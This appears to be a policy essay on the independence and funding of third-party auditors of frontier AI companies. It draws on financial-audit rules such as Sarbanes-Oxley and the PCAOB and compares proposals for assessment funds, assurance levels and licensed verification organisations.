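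Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, public companies still pay their own auditors, but with three restraints. The Act bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. It requires the partner in charge of an audit, and the partner who reviews it, to hand over to someone else after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Public companies and brokers share the board's costs through a compulsory fee.

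In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want a similar ban in AI that would stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. As worded, the ban might not cover Accenture's business with Anthropic. An AI rule would also have to cover evaluators that buy from the company or sell its products.

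Partner rotation is a mild measure because the audit firm keeps the client. Three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to make companies change audit firms as well, but Congress declined. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate AI evaluators after a set period, as Britain does with the auditors of listed companies. Gujarat's old audit system suggests that rotation isn't enough. It limited auditors to three years with each plant, but they falsified readings anyway, since the next plant would also want a lenient auditor.

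Accountants also limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI evaluators could meet such a limit, because there are so few frontier companies. An evaluator that earned equal fees from all six companies in the White House accord would get about 17% of its income from each.

### Three proposals for AI

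Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Leading companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, an amount they put at about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay the evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues, who come from more than 20 organisations, concentrate on how much an audit can establish. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

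- **Level 1** takes weeks and relies heavily on what the company says.
- **Level 2** takes months. Auditors interview staff and repeat a sample of the company's own tests.
- **Level 3** lasts for years, and auditors can examine anything they consider relevant.
- **Level 4** aims to catch deliberate deception, with enough certainty to verify a treaty between countries.

The company can pay for the first two levels, with disclosure and stricter independence rules at level 2. At level 3, someone else has to pay. That seems right, because the company's power over its auditor is most dangerous when outsiders rely on the auditor most. But Brundage and colleagues think level 3 is very difficult to achieve today, so for now their scheme lets companies pay for the audits they can actually get.

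Kalkar and colleagues describe the most complete system, in which licensed evaluators called independent verification organisations would compete for assignments. A law would make companies pay into a fund in advance. Evaluators would submit plans for each job, and a committee at the fund would judge the quality of the plans before comparing prices. The company could object to the winner only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages, with no bonus for favourable results or for finding more failures. A reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto.

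| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund | AI companies, with donors adding to the fund | The fund, under an independent nonprofit | Not settled, though companies that retaliate would face sanctions |
| Assurance levels | The company at levels 1 and 2, another source at level 3 | Mostly left open, with standard contract terms to discourage shopping | A nonprofit like the PCAOB, which could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation |
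| Verification organisations | AI companies, by law | A committee at the fund | An oversight body for evaluators; regulators and courts for companies |

The assessment fund could start soonest because it needs only the companies' agreement, but a company could stop contributing after a bad report. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal would prevent this, but it would need new laws and several institutions that do not yet exist. They would send the full report only to the company, the oversight body and, where necessary, a regulator or court. The public would get a short statement of the result and its limits, so changing who pays would not by itself give readers the evidence.

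Kalkar and colleagues list a California act of September 2026 that lets the state approve verification organisations but does not require any company to use one. An Illinois law of July 2026 goes further and requires large frontier developers to be audited every year from 2028 by auditors who are "financially independent" of frontier companies. That condition is easiest to meet if the company doesn't pay the auditor directly.

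Brundage and colleagues did not choose an alternative to companies paying their evaluators, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026. Under the White House timetable, however, companies are due to hire their own auditors by then.

### Donors, large contributors and scarce experts

Refusing company money replaces one set of interests with another. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with two people from the AI Underwriting Company, among others. The paper recommends particular attention to having insurers or regulators pay auditors. The argument for insurers may well be right, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But insurers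 also stand to gain if AI companies need audits and insurance, so readers should know about the donation.

Whether donations could cover the cost depends on how much AI needs evaluating. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. At $5 million each, continuous audits of the six accord companies would cost $30 million a year. METR alone raised commitments of more than twice that in six months, though it has other work to fund and donors can lose interest. But Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine AI in schools, hiring and other everyday uses. A thousand level 1 audits at $300,000 each would cost $300 million, which donors are unlikely to provide every year.

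A shared fund can raise more money, but its contributors may end up running it. If one company paid $50 million into Koivula and Tlaie's fund and four others paid $10 million each, that company would supply 56% of the money, and the fund's managers would know that they could lose more than half their funding if it left. Companies can also keep a voice in how a fund spends its money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies in 2023, with more than $10 million, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reports that an outside institute would hand out the grants, with advice from a committee that included AI company representatives. That arrangement is tolerable for research grants, but no company should help choose its own evaluator.

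Kalkar and colleagues describe two partial protections. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content decisions, and cannot take the money back. But the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US government and vehicle makers, and separate committees judge its projects independently of the sponsors. For an AI fund, compulsory fees with a cap on any one company's share would probably give more protection than either.

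Even a well-run fund cannot make a company give evaluators access. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African AI evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests, but did not control the computing, data and model access, were at most partly independent. Evaluators inside a company also need its employees to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two researchers dismissed by OpenAI believe they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. A fund could buy computing, but securing access and protecting the staff would take a law or a firm contract.

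Strict independence rules also shrink an already small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many experts hold shares in the companies. Former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly because many of the companies are private. Excluding everyone who holds shares could leave too few people who understand the systems.

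Brundage and colleagues would ban direct shareholdings only for lead auditors and require everyone else to disclose theirs. If requiring a long gap between working for an AI company and auditing would exclude too many people, someone who had recently left one could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who had no such recent tie. The lead auditor could be a figurehead, though, while the specialist with the conflict of interest did the real work. One remedy Brundage and colleagues suggest is to make lead auditors sign the findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.
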